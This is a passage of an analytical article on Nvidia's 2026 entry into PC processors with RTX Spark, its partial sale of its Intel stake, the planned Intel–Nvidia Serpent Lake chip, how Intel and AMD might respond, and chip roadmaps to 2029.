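| 30 September | 161.1 million | about $120 | $19.4 billion |
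| 17 November, if it sold no more | 161.1 million | about $54 | $8.7 billion |

Nvidia sold 53.7 million Intel shares, a quarter of its stake, between July and September, according to a regulatory filing described in EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026). The filing doesn't give the sale price, but if it averaged more than $93, which seems likely, Nvidia recovered its entire $5 billion investment. The remaining shares lost more than $10 billion of their value by mid-November, about nine times the paper loss on 1 June.

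Some investors took the sale as a sign that Nvidia had lost confidence in Intel. *Intel Aktie* reasonably argues that an investor who paid $23 a share might well take some profit above $100, and that the filing gives no evidence of a break between the companies. In the same three months, Nvidia also sold more than half of its shares in Nokia, the network equipment maker, and bought more shares in SpaceX, which is one of its customers (Beren, 2026, *SpaceX Just Passed Intel as Nvidia’s Largest Holding*).

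Nvidia's remaining stake in Intel, about 3% of the company, gives it almost no financial reason to avoid competing with Intel. If RTX Spark cost Intel $1 billion of profit a year, roughly the loss estimated for sales of five million machines, Nvidia's share of that loss would be about $30 million. Nvidia would receive $1.5 billion in revenue from the same machines even if it charged only $300 per chip.

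### The joint Intel–Nvidia PC chip

The planned PC processor would combine Intel's CPU cores with an Nvidia GPU on a chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon in the same package. When Nvidia announced the deal, Huang said the market for chips with an integrated CPU and GPU was large and "underserved". RTX Spark is also such a chip, so Nvidia is entering that market with its own Arm chip and, through Intel, with an x86 chip.

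Neither Intel nor Nvidia has given a release date for their joint products. Tan confirmed in the spring of 2026 that the companies were still working together, and TweakTown's *Intel CEO confirms ongoing collaboration with NVIDIA on new products* cited leaks that the first products might arrive in 2026 or 2027. More recently, TechSpot's *Intel CPUs with Nvidia RTX integrated graphics* relayed a report by the journalist Erdi Özüağ that Intel is aiming for the first quarter of 2028 with a chip code-named Serpent Lake. Mujtaba (2026), in *Intel's Serpent Lake SoCs With NVIDIA RTX GPU Tiles Reportedly Arrive*, and Liang (2026), in *Intel-Nvidia co-developed PC processor to reportedly debut at CES 2028*, give the same quarter, but all three articles may depend on a single leak.

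The leaked Serpent Lake design would remove RTX Spark's main advantage over x86. It has a GPU from Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, and supports LPDDR6, a faster type of laptop memory. If it also supports enough memory, a buyer could run CUDA software and large AI models on a machine that runs old Windows programs without emulation. TechSpot names AMD's Strix Halo as its main target, so AMD could lose more from Serpent Lake than Nvidia would.

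This advantage would make Intel dependent on a competitor. Nvidia supplies the GPU and could save its newest designs for its own chips, and it would presumably take a good part of the price of each processor. The chip is also rumoured to be made by TSMC, which would leave less work for Intel's own factories. The arrangement is safer for Nvidia, because it gets paid whether its customers choose Arm or x86.

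### The choices open to Intel and AMD

| Option | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Faster integrated graphics | Yes | Yes |
| Large unified memory with a big GPU | Not before Serpent Lake | Yes, up to 192 GB |
| Lower prices | Cheaper chips, no known price cut aimed at RTX Spark | Older chips kept on sale, no known price cut aimed at RTX Spark |
| Selling mainly to businesses | One market among several | A stated priority |
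| An Arm chip of its own | No | Reported in 2023, but never released |
| Factory capacity for servers | Yes, the immediate priority | Yes |

Faster integrated graphics can reach far more people than RTX Spark because they come with laptops that people already buy. Games' anti-cheat software also keeps working on these laptops. Intel's Panther Lake laptop chips have a GPU that Tom's Hardware calls impressive, and MSI uses a related chip in a handheld games machine. But a GPU as big as RTX Spark's makes the chip much more expensive and needs faster memory, so AMD puts its biggest integrated GPUs only in costly machines.

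AMD has gone further than Intel with unified memory, and sells its own small desktop, the Ryzen AI Halo, to developers. Techlicious reports AMD's claim that the 128 GB machine can run models with up to 200 billion parameters, which would fill 100 GB at four bits per parameter. AMD had a head start because it designs both CPUs and large GPUs. But it is adding memory to its machines when memory is unusually expensive. Intel's own large-memory project, a GPU called Crescent Island with up to 480 GB, is for data centres.

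Lower prices would do little to draw buyers away from the first RTX Spark machines. Someone who needs CUDA and is willing to spend $4,400 on a laptop won't switch to x86 to save $100. Intel and AMD would also have to give the discount to all the customers who weren't going to leave. They have more reason to compete on price in cheap PCs, where Nvidia has nothing to sell. Neelalojanan pointed to Intel's Wildcat Lake, a budget chip that can work with as little as 8 GB of memory. AMD has brought back the Ryzen 7 5800X3D, a desktop processor that uses the older DDR4 memory many people already own.

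Price cuts might make more sense if Nvidia starts selling chips for less expensive PCs. In June HotHardware described a smaller chip, the N1, with up to 64 GB of memory and a power rating of about 45 watts. Its memory bus is 128 bits wide, half the width of the bigger chip's, so it would run AI models more slowly. It could still suit an ordinary premium laptop, and Intel and AMD sell many more processors for those than for AI workstations.

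Selling to businesses uses x86's strongest advantage, its support for old programs. Su also expected companies to be less sensitive than consumers to higher prices. AMD's choice of machines for Gorgon Halo fits this plan, since HP's is a ZBook, its brand for professional workstations, and Lenovo's is a ThinkCentre office desktop. But AMD is in a weaker position than Intel with many IT departments, so some of the growth Su hopes for would come from taking sales from Intel rather than from resisting Nvidia.

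An Arm chip would protect either company if Windows buyers moved away from x86. Intel sold most of its Arm processor business in 2006, and AMD released an Arm server chip in 2016 that few customers bought. They have little reason to try again while they share nearly all of the Windows market, and doing so would encourage developers to write the native programs that Windows on Arm still lacks.

Intel could also earn money from Arm chips by manufacturing them for other companies. Özüağ reports that Apple, which replaced Intel's processors in Macs with its own Arm chips, is negotiating to have Mac chips made on Intel's 18A manufacturing process. The first shipments would come no earlier than the second or third quarter of 2027. This is also a leak, and the deal depends on Intel making 18A work well enough.

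Servers are the best use of scarce factory capacity for now. In October, Intel's Tan called producing more Xeon server chips the immediate priority, Blackwood reports. AMD's Su is also trying to secure more supply for data centres. Server demand is growing while PC demand falls, so Intel loses little by neglecting PCs in 2027.

The choice could become harder in 2028. Intel makes both Panther Lake and its newest many-core server chip, Clearwater Forest, on 18A. Diamond Rapids, a server chip due in 2027, will use an improved version, 18A-P (Tom's Hardware's *Computex 2026 Live* (2026)). Intel will therefore have to divide much of the same equipment between PC and server chips. If PC sales recover just as Nvidia's second PC chip arrives, an Intel shortage would give PC makers a reason to order from other suppliers, as they did during the last shortage, when they turned mostly to AMD.

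### The roadmaps for 2027 to 2029

| Year | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Diamond Rapids for servers (official); "Raptor Lake Next" for desktops (leak) | Medusa PC processors (official) | Vera Rubin Spark, 2027 or 2028 (official) |
| 2028 | Serpent Lake with Nvidia graphics, first quarter (leak) | No PC chip announced; Medusa Halo, a successor to Gorgon Halo, has no firm date (leak) | Vera Rubin Spark, if not out in 2027 |
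| 2029 | Nothing published for PCs | Continued support for the AM5 desktop socket (official) | Rosa Feynman Spark, 2029 or 2030 (official) |

Nvidia's dates for the RTX Spark successors are imprecise because they come from a slide that Huang showed in June. heise online (2026) reads the slide as placing Vera Rubin Spark in 2027–2028 and Rosa Feynman Spark in 2029–2030, while PC Gamer's *Nvidia sets out roadmap for RTX Spark, its new PC platform* puts Rosa Feynman Spark in 2030. The later dates are safer to plan around, since the first reports of an Nvidia PC chip were more than a year too early. ProPakistani's *Nvidia Is Already Planning RTX Spark Successors* (2026) calls the successors N2X and N3X.

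The table makes Nvidia look better prepared than it is. Nvidia needs to publish its plans because PC makers and software companies will not invest in an Arm platform that might disappear, as Windows RT did. Huang promised that every future generation of Nvidia's chips would include a Spark version, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lays out RTX Spark roadmap for laptops and desktop PCs* (2026) calls an important point of trust. Intel and AMD can keep their later designs secret because nobody doubts that they will keep making x86 processors.

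The most important planned change in Vera Rubin Spark is LPDDR6, because memory bandwidth limits both RTX Spark and AMD's current chips. The first company to put faster memory in a large-memory PC should have a clear lead among people who run AI models. If the Serpent Lake leak is right, Intel and Nvidia could both offer Rubin graphics with LPDDR6 in 2028, Intel with x86 processors and Nvidia with Arm. Their relative sales would then be the best available measure of how much buyers value x86 compatibility.

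AMD's promise about AM5 matters to desktop PC owners because it lets them fit a new processor without replacing the motherboard. RTX Spark is built into complete machines, so it doesn't suit people who like to upgrade their PCs one part at a time.

### The x86 advisory group

Intel and AMD formed the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group in October 2024, four months after Qualcomm's Copilot+ PCs went on sale. The founding members included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Dell, HP and Lenovo, along with Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games. The group aims to keep Intel's and AMD's versions of x86 compatible as both companies add new instructions.

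Intel and AMD had often failed to support the same instructions. Intel introduced AVX-512, which works on 512 bits of data at once, and then removed it from its consumer chips while AMD was adding it to its own. Developers could not assume that a new PC would run these instructions, so many didn't use them.

After a year, Intel and AMD announced four common features:

- FRED is a faster and more reliable way for the processor to switch between an ordinary program and the kernel.
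- AVX10 replaces the various versions of AVX with a common set of instructions.
- ChkTag detects when a program uses memory it shouldn't, a frequent cause of security holes. Arm has had a similar feature for years.
- ACE is a standard set of instructions for multiplying the tables of numbers that AI models use.

The two companies have since worked together on software as well. Blackwood reports that they combined their x86 improvements for PyTorch, the most popular software for building AI models, in a shared library called oneDNN. Developers can now get good performance from both companies' CPUs with less separate work for each.

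None of this will decide many laptop sales soon, because developers have to support older processors for years after a new instruction appears. It could eventually make Windows programs harder to run on Arm PCs, since Prism must translate any new x86 instructions that those programs come to rely on. But the group doesn't bind its members to x86, and Microsoft, Dell, HP and Lenovo all belong to it while also backing RTX Spark.

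### Signs that the responses are working or failing

| What to watch | Working | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| PCs with AMD's large-memory chips | Several big makers add them to their main laptop ranges | They remain a handful of models |
| Revenue per x86 PC processor, about $180 in the third quarter of 2026 | Steady, even as PC sales fall | A steep drop while Nvidia is selling cheaper chips |
| Business laptops | Dell, HP and Lenovo keep RTX Spark to creative and developer models | One of them offers it in a standard office range |
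| Serpent Lake | An official date close to Vera Rubin Spark's | A delay beyond 2028, or an older GPU than Nvidia's own chip has |
| Arm's share of PC processors outside Macs, about 5% in early 2026 | Little change | A gain of two points or more in a year |

Arm's share is the most direct measure, but it can rise because of Chromebooks or Qualcomm. Revenue per processor is also ambiguous, because it would fall if Wildcat Lake succeeded. A price cut aimed at Nvidia would more likely show up in profit margins on expensive laptop chips, but neither company publishes those margins separately. AMD's sales are an especially poor guide on their own, because AMD could keep gaining customers from Intel while both companies lost some to Nvidia.

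The first useful evidence should come in January 2027, when PC makers present their new models at the CES trade show. The number of laptops with AMD's large-memory chips will indicate whether Gizmodo's complaint still applies. Nvidia's next filing, due by mid-February, will show whether it kept its remaining Intel shares through the autumn crash.
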